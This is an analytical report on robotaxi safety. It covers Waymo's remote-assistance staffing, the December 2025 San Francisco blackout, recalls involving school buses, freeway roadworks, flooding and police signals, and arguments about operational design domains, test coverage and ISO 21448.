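Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports that, as of February 17, 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles. The fleet drove more than 4 million miles a week, which is about 340 miles for each hour an agent was on duty.

These figures don't show how often the cars request help. If each request took an agent 30 seconds, 70 agents could handle up to one request every 3 miles, but they might receive far fewer. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles request help, and several described the figure as confidential. Waymo says its rate per mile has fallen, and that the car resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. Motional said unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and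 about 6% in 2026, after it improved the car's ability to change lanes and go around obstacles.

A low average rate helps with costs, but capacity in an emergency depends on how many cars ask at the same time.

### A thousand cars ask at once

Suppose that 1,000 cars ask for help at the same moment, each request takes one person two minutes, and 40 people are on duty. The requests need 2,000 minutes of work, so the queue takes 2,000 / 40 = 50 minutes to clear. The average car waits 24 minutes before anyone looks at its request. If the same 1,000 requests were spread evenly over an hour, they would keep only about 33 people busy, and hardly any car would wait.

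The queue may not clear if the cause persists. Suppose each car drives for 10 minutes after receiving an answer, reaches another dark traffic signal and asks again. The 40 people can answer 20 requests a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars gets an answer every 50 minutes. It spends 10 of those minutes driving, 2 receiving help and 38 waiting. Eliminating the wait would take at least 167 people.

Hiring enough people for the worst hour would be expensive, since most of them would have little to do the rest of the time. The operator can also reduce the number of requests, shorten each one, or take cars off the road before the queue grows. The order in which requests are answered matters too. Smith noticed robotaxis in San Francisco blocking other robotaxis, and helping the car at the front first could have freed the ones behind it.

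### San Francisco, December 20, 2025

On a Saturday before Christmas, a fire at a substation contributed to a power cut across nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic signals went dark, and Waymo's cars began stopping in junctions and traffic lanes.

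The cars' rule is to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. This time there were too many requests. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars are designed to be cautious, so "they wait until their requests are addressed by RA [remote assistance] agents".

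City officials gave their side in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also speaks for the police, fire and emergency management departments. Together, the two filings give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Some signals are dark, but Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them |
| 2:20 pm | The first fire crew reaches the substation and finds a Waymo car blocking traffic, which firefighters have to move |
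| About 3:00 pm | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal |
| 5:14 pm | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, and a disabled Waymo car delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters are sent to a working fire, and a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
| 5:53 pm | A dispatcher who called about the blocked fire unit is still on hold with Waymo |
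| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives its largest number of reports about stopped cars |

Waymo had 829 vehicles in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and staff or others had to retrieve it in the rest. Waymo cautions that ordinary congestion and other drivers caused some of the stops.

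Its cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, the cars would have made fewer than one for every four crossings. A human driver who stopped like that so often would be a serious nuisance, but the car's basic rule for dark signals worked most of the time.

The city identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. SFMTA says the true numbers are higher, because staff were busy with the emergency. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had to move cars, while the city's records show at least four.

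Waymo's human support was overloaded for both first responders and passengers. Dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's first-responder hotline, which took 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline had also failed to produce an effective response during an emergency in June 2025, when the mayor had to text the company. Transport Topics (2025) describes a passenger who gave up trying to reach customer support after about three minutes, got out and walked.

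The illustration with 1,000 cars is similar in scale to that evening, but the real requests arrived over several hours. If each of the 1,593 long stops had needed two minutes of an agent's time, the total would have been about 53 hours, which 40 people could cover in about 80 minutes. That total leaves out requests that agents answered quickly, though. Waymo's filing doesn't give the total number of requests or the number of agents on duty, so nobody outside the company can calculate how long the queue was or how many extra people would have cleared it.

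Waymo at first refused to release even the number of stops. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative cited trade secrets at a January 9 hearing. Three weeks later, Waymo disclosed the figures voluntarily.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. This is a sensible fix because it reduces the number of requests without requiring hundreds of extra staff. But it only covers power cuts, and an earthquake or a large fire could make many cars ask about something else. Phone networks may also fail, as some did that weekend, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo says its cars can keep driving without a connection until they find a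 place to pull over, but hundreds of cars pulling over along an evacuation route would create a different problem. The city wants regulators to require emergency plans that companies have tested in joint exercises.

### Optional advice or part of the safety system?

Waymo describes remote assistance as advice that the car can reject. The car handles all real-time driving, including emergency braking. Aurora says its safety requirements ensure that a truck stays safe if nobody responds. On this view, slow or missing help delays the vehicle without making it unsafe.

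Koopman disagrees. He regards current robotaxi services as joint systems of computer and human drivers, and thinks they couldn't operate safely without the humans except under very restricted conditions. An agent who decides whether a light is red is making a safety decision, whatever the company calls it. Tesla's letter partly supports both positions. It says the car is designed to drive safely without remote assistance, but also that remote staff "play a critical part in supporting vehicle safety".

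Part of the disagreement is about what counts as safety. Waymo is right that its agents don't prevent collisions in real time, because nobody could answer a question fast enough to stop a car hitting a child. But its cars were designed to wait at dark traffic lights for an answer, and some waited in the way of emergency vehicles. The school bus case suggests that a wrong answer can also lead directly to a dangerous manoeuvre. In both cases, the outcome depended on the agent as well as the software, which supports Koopman's view.

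If remote assistance is only a convenience, a company can choose its staffing by weighing wages against delays. If it is part of the safety system, the company needs a maximum waiting time and evidence that it can meet that limit even on the worst day. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage shows a need to regulate how operators use remote help. Zoox already monitors how busy its remote agents are, and when they are stretched it can bring in more of them or reduce the number of robotaxis available.

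## Which situations have defeated vehicles on public roads?

Most of the situations behind the recalls and investigations since 2023 would be familiar to any driver, such as a stopped school bus, a closed lane, a flooded road or a police officer directing traffic. Waymo's cars kept making similar mistakes around school buses and freeway roadworks after the company had reported fixes.

Much of the evidence comes from recall reports. An American manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, even if it has already fixed the defect. In a robotaxi recall, the operator usually sends new software to its own cars. The manufacturer writes the report itself, including the explanation of the cause.

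### Stopped school buses

Drivers in Texas have to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading, and stay stopped. Waymo's cars sometimes stopped but drove on too soon. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, Waymo traced the fault to a feature that keeps its cars from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. The feature began causing this behaviour only after a software release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025, changed how the cars predict what other road users intend. The software could then treat a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and move the car off to clear the path.

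Staying stopped for a school bus and keeping out of other vehicles' way are both sensible aims, but they had come into conflict, as aims can in a hand-written rulebook. Between November 5 and 17, 2025, Waymo installed new software that gives priority to staying stopped for the bus. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions connected with the fault. Mauricio Peña, its chief safety officer, said in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the cars now did better than human drivers around school buses.

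The school district in Austin, Texas, didn't think Waymo's repair had solved the problem. It had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year, and its lawyer wrote on November 20 that five of them came after a letter Waymo had sent on November 5, according to School Transportation News. Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that Waymo refused the district's request to keep its cars off the road during the school run. The five violations are weak evidence that the repair failed, because some of the cars may not have received it yet.

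In early December the district tried to help by offering Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars. In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo described the exercise as collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions". Such data could help a car recognise flashing lights, but it would do little for a car that recognises the bus and then decides it is in the way.

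The violations continued in January. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes the one on January 12. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent an agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Four human drivers passed the stopped bus, and the agent answered "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus, and the driver behind followed. As far as this account shows, the ranking that Waymo had repaired did not cause the violation, since the car stayed where it was until the agent gave the wrong answer.

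An earlier case in Atlanta was also different. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the car came out of a side street, crossed in front of the bus near children who were getting off, and turned left around it. If events are the same kind only when a single fix handles them all, "stopped school bus" covers at least two kinds.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a repair worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's finding that "a majority of incidents" came after the date of the repair. The repair therefore did not stop all the violations, but it may still have reduced them. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair was complete, and about 19 weeks followed until the end of March. Even if the repair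 had halved the weekly rate of incidents, slightly more than half of them would have come after it.

Waymo responded that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation can lead to a citation only if somebody records it.

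### Roadworks on freeways

On April 11 and 19, 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put "operational mitigations" in place, including better awareness of closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and into active roadworks.

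CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* includes an account from Elliot Slade, a passenger in one May incident. He said the car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights, with police in the distance, and he thought he and his fiancée were going to die.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. It attributed the failures to cars "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance of other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. The first fault, in which a car recognises the roadworks but drives in to avoid something else, requires a different ranking of dangers, while the second requires better perception or interpretation. Waymo worked on both. The new software was also meant to slow the car when it detected a possible construction zone, and to respond better to emergency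 vehicles there. Freeway driving began to resume on June 25, and every driverless car had the update by June 29.

The repair failed that autumn. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, Waymo's later recall report lists eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. None caused a collision or an injury. On November 5, three cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 tried to get past a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back every lane. A video described by Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, shows that an officer had to swerve in front of the car to slow it down.

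In a traffic break, patrol cars may signal drivers to stay back only by how they move, without cones or signs. A planner that treats the patrol cars as slow traffic may therefore overtake them. Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco considers automated vehicles safer than human drivers overall, but he said of them in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) that "many times, it can't understand context".

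California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV said the Burlingame incident had happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions", according to WOKV's *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). To get the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

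Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions. It then suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets too, so the suspension covered the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Koopman welcomed the order, calling it "more of a firm hand than we've seen before."

On November 19, Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles over closed freeway lanes. It was still working on a remedy the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, and in the meantime its driverless cars are staying off freeways. Restricting the operational design domain (ODD) this way prevents the failure while the restriction is in place, but it does not make the software better at recognising a closed lane.

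The 13 incidents in the June recall fell on only three dates, with one in the first week of trouble, five on a single day in Phoenix and seven on a single day in the Bay Area. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, whereas human drivers vary. Seven cars in one set of roadworks therefore count as one sighting in a Good-Turing estimate, although each car is a separate danger to the workers.

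### Flood water

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow but not stop for such water on higher-speed roads.

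The car had detected the danger, so better detection alone would not have prevented the failure. Waymo doesn't explain in its report why the fault was limited to faster roads. One possible reason is that the planner gave too much weight to the danger of stopping in a fast lane.

The same day, Waymo introduced an interim remedy that used weather-related restrictions and map changes to keep cars out of places and weather where they were likely to meet a flooded high-speed road. These measures can work well for a low-lying road in a forecast storm, but they might not help with a burst water main on a dry day. In its reply, NHTSA reminded Waymo that it still had to describe a final remedy.

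### Police officers and emergency crews

Waymo's other recall of November 19 concerned hand signals. On May 8, 2026, a Waymo car stopped at a junction on an officer's signal. Passing traffic then hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

A crash report from Austin, reproduced as Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), probably describes the same event, although the published version omits the day. According to the report, an officer had directed the other driver into the junction. The Waymo car was moving at 8 mph, nobody reported an injury, and both vehicles needed towing. Waymo reported that the car was within its ODD.

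An order to stop still applies after the officer disappears behind a truck, so the controller has to store it until someone cancels it. Waymo finished updating its cars for hand signals on November 6, six months after the crash, and it's too early to judge the update.

Self-driving cars have also obstructed emergency crews. In March 2026 one blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting in Austin, where such cars had already ignored police officers and blocked traffic, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026) describes a car that blocked responders for more than three minutes after a gas explosion. A remote worker had asked an officer for identification before acting. Checking identity is a reasonable defence against interference with a robotaxi, but here it delayed emergency responders.

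### Truly unusual collisions

Waymo issued its first recall in February 2024, after two of its cars hit the same pickup in Phoenix within minutes of each other. Waymo said that a tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so that it lay across two lanes, and that the cars' software had mispredicted the pickup's path. The Independent's *Driverless Waymo taxis blocked from working in new cities after accidents* (2024) reports that the company called this a "rare scenario". Both cars had detected the pickup, but their software predicted it would move in the direction its wheels pointed.

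The most serious case involved Cruise, then a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. When Cruise recalled 950 vehicles, it explained that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, after which it was programmed to leave the traffic lane. Pulling over is normally a sensible way to reach a minimal risk condition, but the car should have stayed still because a person was under it.

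Cruise changed its software to keep the vehicle still in such a case. It estimated that without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 to 100 million miles. California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits that October. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had returned to driverless service, so the change was never tested in driverless operation.

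Waymo's cars hit chains and gates across roads at low speed at least seven times between 2022 and 2024, and the company recalled 1,212 vehicles in May 2025. According to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*, the software sometimes failed to detect thin objects. Waymo had already finished installing the fix by late December 2024, and none of its later recalls covered in this report concerns the same fault.

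### People who are hard to see

NHTSA opened its best-known investigation of Tesla in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility caused by conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The cars were using Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system. Any failure of the cameras to detect a hazard was therefore only part of the cause, since the driver also had to miss it or react too late. The agency later opened an investigation of the driverless Cybercab, one day after the car's launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

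In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opens the federal investigation, records one injury. Waymo says that the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, and that its car detected the child immediately and slowed from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before contact. At 6 mph a car has about an eighth of the energy it has at 17 mph, so the braking probably prevented much worse injuries. Waymo argues that an attentive human driver would have hit the child faster. Investigators also have to consider whether 17 mph, the car's speed before it detected the child, was too fast for passing a double-parked SUV near a school.

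### The cases side by side

The table sorts the cases by the stage of the driving process that seems to have failed. "Foreseeable" means that any developer would know about that general kind of situation, even if the developer in that case had missed the particular form it took.

| Case | What failed | How unusual was it? | Did the first repair hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains and gates (Waymo) | Perception | Common, partly unanticipated | Apparently |
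| Angled pickup under tow (Waymo) | Interpretation | Rare and unanticipated | Apparently, with little to test it |
| Woman under the car (Cruise) | Interpretation | Rare and unanticipated | Never tested in driverless service |
| Glare, fog and dust (Tesla, supervised) | Perception, apparently, and the human driver | Common and foreseeable | Not established |
| Stopped school buses (Waymo) | Interpretation, by the car or by a remote agent | Common, partly unanticipated | No |
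| Flooded fast road (Waymo) | Action | Uncommon but foreseeable | Interim restriction only |
| Freeway roadworks, spring (Waymo) | Interpretation, action or both | Common and foreseeable | No, twice |
| Closed freeway lanes, autumn (Waymo) | Not established | Common and foreseeable | No software remedy yet |
| Police traffic break (Waymo) | Interpretation, probably | Uncommon but foreseeable | No software remedy yet |
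| Hidden police officer (Waymo) | Interpretation, through lost memory | Uncommon, partly unanticipated | Too early to tell |
| Blocked emergency crews (Austin and Dallas) | Action or remote help | Uncommon but foreseeable | Not established |
| Child behind an SUV (Waymo) | Possibly speed before the child appeared | Uncommon but foreseeable | Under investigation |

Only two of the twelve rows describe situations that were both rare and unanticipated. In most of the others, the developer knew about the general situation but had missed a form of it or provided a response that didn't work. Perception failures alone explain few of the cases. More often, the car detected the bus, the water or the officer but then drew the wrong conclusion or chose the wrong action.

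Common situations test a repair sooner than rare ones do, so fewer repeat failures after a rare fault don't show that a company repaired it better. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week, so a repair that fails once in a thousand encounters will produce violations every week. A crash like Cruise's might occur once in 100 million miles. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's did in early 2026, would encounter that situation about twice a year, so a useless repair could appear to work for months.

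Reporting also affects which failures appear. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film drivers who pass them, and a district without cameras would have recorded far fewer violations by the same cars. The federal figures are also incomplete, because NHTSA marked the total number of school bus incidents in its query as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The table includes no Chinese operators because NHTSA has no authority over robotaxis in Wuhan or Shenzhen.

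Waymo accounts for most of the rows in the table partly because it has driven so many driverless miles. A company with a hundredth of its mileage could have a worse system and no recalls. Waymo also reports a lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers have. That is compatible with the table, since most of these failures ended without a collision.

The cases provide little evidence about whether written rules or learned models cope better. The school bus fault arose when a new prediction method interacted with an older feature, and Waymo's report doesn't specify whether either was a trained model. Waymo's remedy for roadworks combined better recognition, a new order of priorities, lower speeds, operational changes and more remote assistance. Any of these could have failed when the cars entered closed lanes again that autumn.

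## How is variety used to argue that an automated vehicle is safe or unsafe?

Before a company removes the human driver, its safety argument has to cover situations that haven't happened yet. One way to make that argument is to compare the variety of situations on the road with the variety of responses the car's controller can make. People have used versions of this comparison to argue that no driverless car can be safe, that a car is safe if it stays within a small enough domain, that a car is safe because its tests covered the domain, and that the developer has to keep learning after launch.

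Few writers on vehicle safety cite Ashby for these arguments. Gansch and Adee, two engineers at Bosch, cite him for the good regulator theorem but never mention his law of requisite variety. Chin and colleagues and *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (2022) use that law, but neither work is about vehicles. Safety engineers usually make similar arguments in terms of open contexts, uncertainty or complexity.

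### No finite controller can match an open road

In its simplest form, the argument against driverless cars goes like this:

1. A controller needs a separate response for each situation it has to handle.
2. An open road can produce an unlimited number of situations.
3. Every controller has a finite number of responses.
4. Therefore some situations will defeat any controller.
5. Therefore no automated vehicle is safe on an open road.

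*A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* states Ashby's law in the form of Premise 1, but the premise is false for roads because one response, braking, works in a vast number of situations. Another problem with the argument is that it would show nobody can drive safely if human drivers also have a finite number of responses.

A better version of the argument starts from which situations the controller can tell apart. Step 4 follows if every controller on an open road eventually meets two situations that it can't distinguish and that share no acceptable response. The example of the stop sign in a worker's hand makes this plausible, but the claim still needs evidence about roads and controllers, which Ashby's law doesn't provide.

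Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019), in *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts*, similarly conclude that no complex system in an open context will ever be "perfectly valid", by which they mean free of all risk. They call an open context infinitely complex, and imagine an omniscient observer who can classify every combination of a system's purpose, context and design as perfectly valid or not. Engineers with that classification would only have to check their car against it, but they don't have it, and it would be too complicated to use if they did.

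They don't go on to step 5. Their goal is a system without unreasonable risk, and a system can meet that goal even if there are infinitely many situations it can't handle. For example, if the most common one occurs once per 2 billion miles and each of the others occurs half as often as the one before, together they occur only once per billion miles. Step 5 therefore needs another premise about how often the unhandled situations occur and how much harm they do.

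Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that a vehicle that immobilises itself to avoid a crash can increase the risk to society by blocking emergency vehicles. Waymo's cars blocked emergency vehicles in this way during the San Francisco power cut. This counts against the claim that one response is enough because stopping is acceptable everywhere. Having many responses doesn't prove that a vehicle is safe either. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* notes that a system with a different response for every condition may still choose the wrong ones.

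### Shrinking the domain until the controller matches it

If the road has too much variety for the controller, the operator can restrict the ODD:

1. A car is safe if its controller responds acceptably to every situation it meets.
2. A small enough ODD contains only situations that the controller handles acceptably.
3. The operator can keep the car inside that ODD.
4. Therefore the operator can make the car safe by shrinking the ODD.

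Gansch and Adee recommend restricting the ODD as a form of "uncertainty prevention". They say engineers should generally try prevention first because it removes the need for other measures. They base this on developers' lack of knowledge and do not appeal to requisite variety. Waymo decides whether it is ready to deploy partly by analyzing the risks specific to a particular ODD, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020).

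Premise 2 is the weakest because an operator can exclude freeways, snow or night driving, but not a situation that nobody has thought of. *Setting AI in context* (Heyn et al., 2022) says that a specific level of safety is guaranteed only in a clearly specified and tested ODD. It also points out that SAE's definition of an ODD leaves open how to argue that an ODD description is complete.

Even in a narrow domain, a car may also need a response it doesn't have. *Safety, complexity and automated driving* (Burton, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Britain's smart motorways, where a red X above a lane means that drivers must leave it. The rules then under consultation for automated lane-keeping systems didn't mention these signs or require a car to be able to change lanes. A car could therefore have met those rules and stayed on the motorway without being able to respond correctly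 to a red X. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) describes the general problem that an operational design domain specifies where a system may drive but not what it must demonstrably do there, and proposes a taxonomy of behaviours to fill the gap.

Premise 3 requires the car or its operator to notice when conditions change. Shakeri cites a 2018 proposal for restricting the ODD while the vehicle is operating. But a car may already have left its ODD by the time it detects the change, for example on a flooded road.

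Restricting the ODD can also replace one risk with another. When Waymo's cars stay off freeways, they can't enter a closed freeway lane, but they pass more junctions and pedestrians on a trip across the city. The argument works best for a hazard that the operator already knows about and can exclude without creating another.

### Testing every combination

A developer may claim that its tests cover the ODD:

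1. The attributes and values in the ODD description capture every difference that matters.
2. The tests cover the combinations of those values.
3. A car that passes the test for a combination will handle every real situation that fits it.
4. The car passed all the tests.
5. Therefore the car is safe in its ODD.

Engineers can take the attributes from a published taxonomy, such as ISO 34503 (2023), the British specification PAS 1883 (2020) or the 2020 lexicon of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group. PAS 1883 sorts conditions into scenery (such as road layout), environmental conditions (such as rain) and dynamic elements (such as traffic).

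Suppose an ODD has ten attributes with five values each, which gives 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. Many faults depend on only one or two values, so engineers might instead test every pair of values, such as "heavy rain" with "roundabout". Ten attributes form 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, so there are only 1,125 pairs of values to cover.

Each test includes 45 of them, one for each pair of attributes. At least 25 tests are necessary, because any two attributes have 25 pairs of values. The following method needs 45:

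1. Number the values of each attribute from 0 to 4, and split the attributes into two groups, A₀ to A₄ and B₀ to B₄.
2. For every x and y from 0 to 4, run a test in which Aᵢ and Bᵢ both equal the remainder when x + i·y is divided by 5. These 25 tests cover every pair of values for any two attributes with different subscripts.
3. Attributes with the same subscript, such as A₁ and B₁, have had only matching values so far. Run 20 more tests, in which all the A attributes have one value and all the B attributes have another.

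The 45 tests cover 100% of the pairs but less than 0.0005% of the full combinations, so it would be very misleading to report "100% coverage" without adding "of pairs".

### What pair coverage misses

Ten attributes form 120 groups of three, and each group has 125 combinations of values, making 15,000 in total. Each test includes one combination from each group, so the 45 tests can include at most 45 × 120 = 5,400 and miss at least 64%. Waymo's collision after a police officer disappeared from view required three conditions together: the officer's signal, the passing traffic and a junction that looked clear. A set of tests could include every pair of these conditions without ever including all three together.

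The order of events mattered too, because a list of attributes describing a single moment can't distinguish an officer who disappears behind traffic from one who was hidden from the start.

With enough computing power, a developer can satisfy premise 2 completely for a short list of attributes, but premises 1 and 3 would still need to be established. If a simulated test takes 30 seconds, 1,000 simulators can run all 9,765,625 combinations of ten attributes in less than four days. With twenty attributes, the same simulators would take about 90,000 years, although the number of pairs would rise only to 4,750.

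Premise 1 depends on the car as well as the road. Poddey and colleagues note that metal structures may matter to a car that uses radar, while heat radiation may be irrelevant to a car without a thermal sensor, unless the heat disturbs the system in some other way. A list made for one design can therefore omit something that matters to another. They call this the "representativeness challenge". Statistical arguments need a representative sample, and they say nobody can obtain one for a complex system in a changing open context without a valid analysis of the system's purpose, context and design.

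Premise 3 fails when one combination of values includes situations that differ in an important way. If the attribute "traffic control" has the value "stop sign", a test with a sign on a post also counts as covering a sign held by a worker. Adding the value "hand-held stop sign" fixes that case, but only once someone has noticed the difference. Passing a single test also doesn't show how reliable the car is. A perception network might recognise the worker in one simulated image and miss the same worker in a different coat.

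Pair coverage is still useful for finding faults. If a car fails when heavy rain and a roundabout occur together, these 45 tests include that combination, though the version tested might not expose the fault. Passing all 45 tests is much weaker evidence that no dangerous faults remain.

### The developer as the controller

Gansch and Adee apply cybernetics to the company instead of the car. In their control loop, the organisation that develops the car is the controller, and the car in its surroundings is the system under control. Engineers observe that system by analysing the domain, and influence it through what they build. Prototypes and observations from the road then provide feedback. Their argument amounts to this:

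1. A car on an open road will meet situations that its developers didn't foresee.
2. The organisation can find out about these situations and change the car or its ODD.
3. A good controller needs an accurate model of the system it controls.
4. Therefore the organisation needs an accurate model of the car and its surroundings, and has to keep correcting it.

Gansch and Adee separate three kinds of uncertainty in this model, using a universe with two planets as an example. Suppose an observer records only how often each planet appears in each region of space. The model then gives probabilities, and the remaining randomness is aleatory uncertainty. If the observer has too few sightings to know those probabilities exactly, or treats lumpy planets as perfect points, the error is epistemic uncertainty, a known gap. If there is a third planet the observer has never considered, the model has ontological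 uncertainty, an unknown gap. More measurements of the same kind will reduce epistemic uncertainty, but accounting for the third planet requires a different model.

They then apply the distinction to a camera system that recognises only cars and pedestrians. In their invented figures, 60% of the objects it meets are cars, 30% are pedestrians and 10% are something else. The system reports nothing for 4.5% of the cars and pedestrians and 70% of the other objects. Overall it misses 11% of objects, and about 63% of those misses are other objects. Improving the recognition of cars and pedestrians could therefore remove only about a third of the misses. The probabilities given for the system's possible results on other objects add up to 0.9 instead of 1, apparently by mistake, but adding the missing 0.1 to any of those results would raise the 63% to no more than 66%.

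Finding a real value for that 10% is hard. The camera system can't supply it, because it has no class for those objects. Engineers would have to estimate it from road data, for example with the Good-Turing method, after people had reviewed the recordings for objects the software missed.

Premise 3 is the good regulator theorem, which doesn't prove what Gansch and Adee need. But they need only the more modest premise that a company will have trouble choosing the right repair if it doesn't understand why its car failed. Waymo changed the priority its cars gave to stopped school buses, and a later violation followed a wrong answer from a remote agent. A better account of the ways a car can pass a school bus might have led Waymo to fix both problems at once. In its guidance, the University of York similarly asks developers to define and validate a model of the operating domain as part of the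 safety case.

Premise 2 has limits that are harder to remove. A company can correct a fault only after somebody notices it, and the correction takes time. If the remaining situations form a heavy tail, each correction also prevents few future failures.

Gansch and Adee accept that in-car measures such as redundant sensors and networks that estimate their own uncertainty can hardly cope with unknown gaps. They say correction from field observations works better, but that the car still needs some tolerance for unforeseen situations because prevention and correction won't be enough. Their argument therefore establishes a continuing duty for the company, but it doesn't show that the car is safe at launch.

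### ISO 21448 and the unknown hazardous area

ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a broken part, divides scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

A triggering condition is part of a scenario that sets off hazardous behaviour, such as low sun that blinds a camera. If the engineers know about the condition but the car still behaves dangerously, the scenario is in area 2. They can move the scenario to area 1 by adding another sensor, or exclude it from the ODD. If they have never considered the condition, the scenario is in area 3, and testing or analysis has to reveal it before they can address it.

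Which area a scenario falls into depends on the car and on what its developers know, so it can change while the road stays the same. When Waymo's 2025 software release made its cars more likely to drive past stopped school buses, it created hazardous scenarios that Waymo presumably didn't know about, without any change in the traffic.

The standard's test for area 3 resembles a comparison of varieties, but it is better because it is based on how likely the unhandled situations are rather than how many there are.

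In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) criticise the standard for not explaining how to set a numerical criterion for the unknown triggering conditions that remain. They think some will always remain in a complex system. Engineers can easily predict that bright light may affect a camera, but other triggering conditions are complicated interactions between the surroundings and the state of the system that may be impossible to predict.

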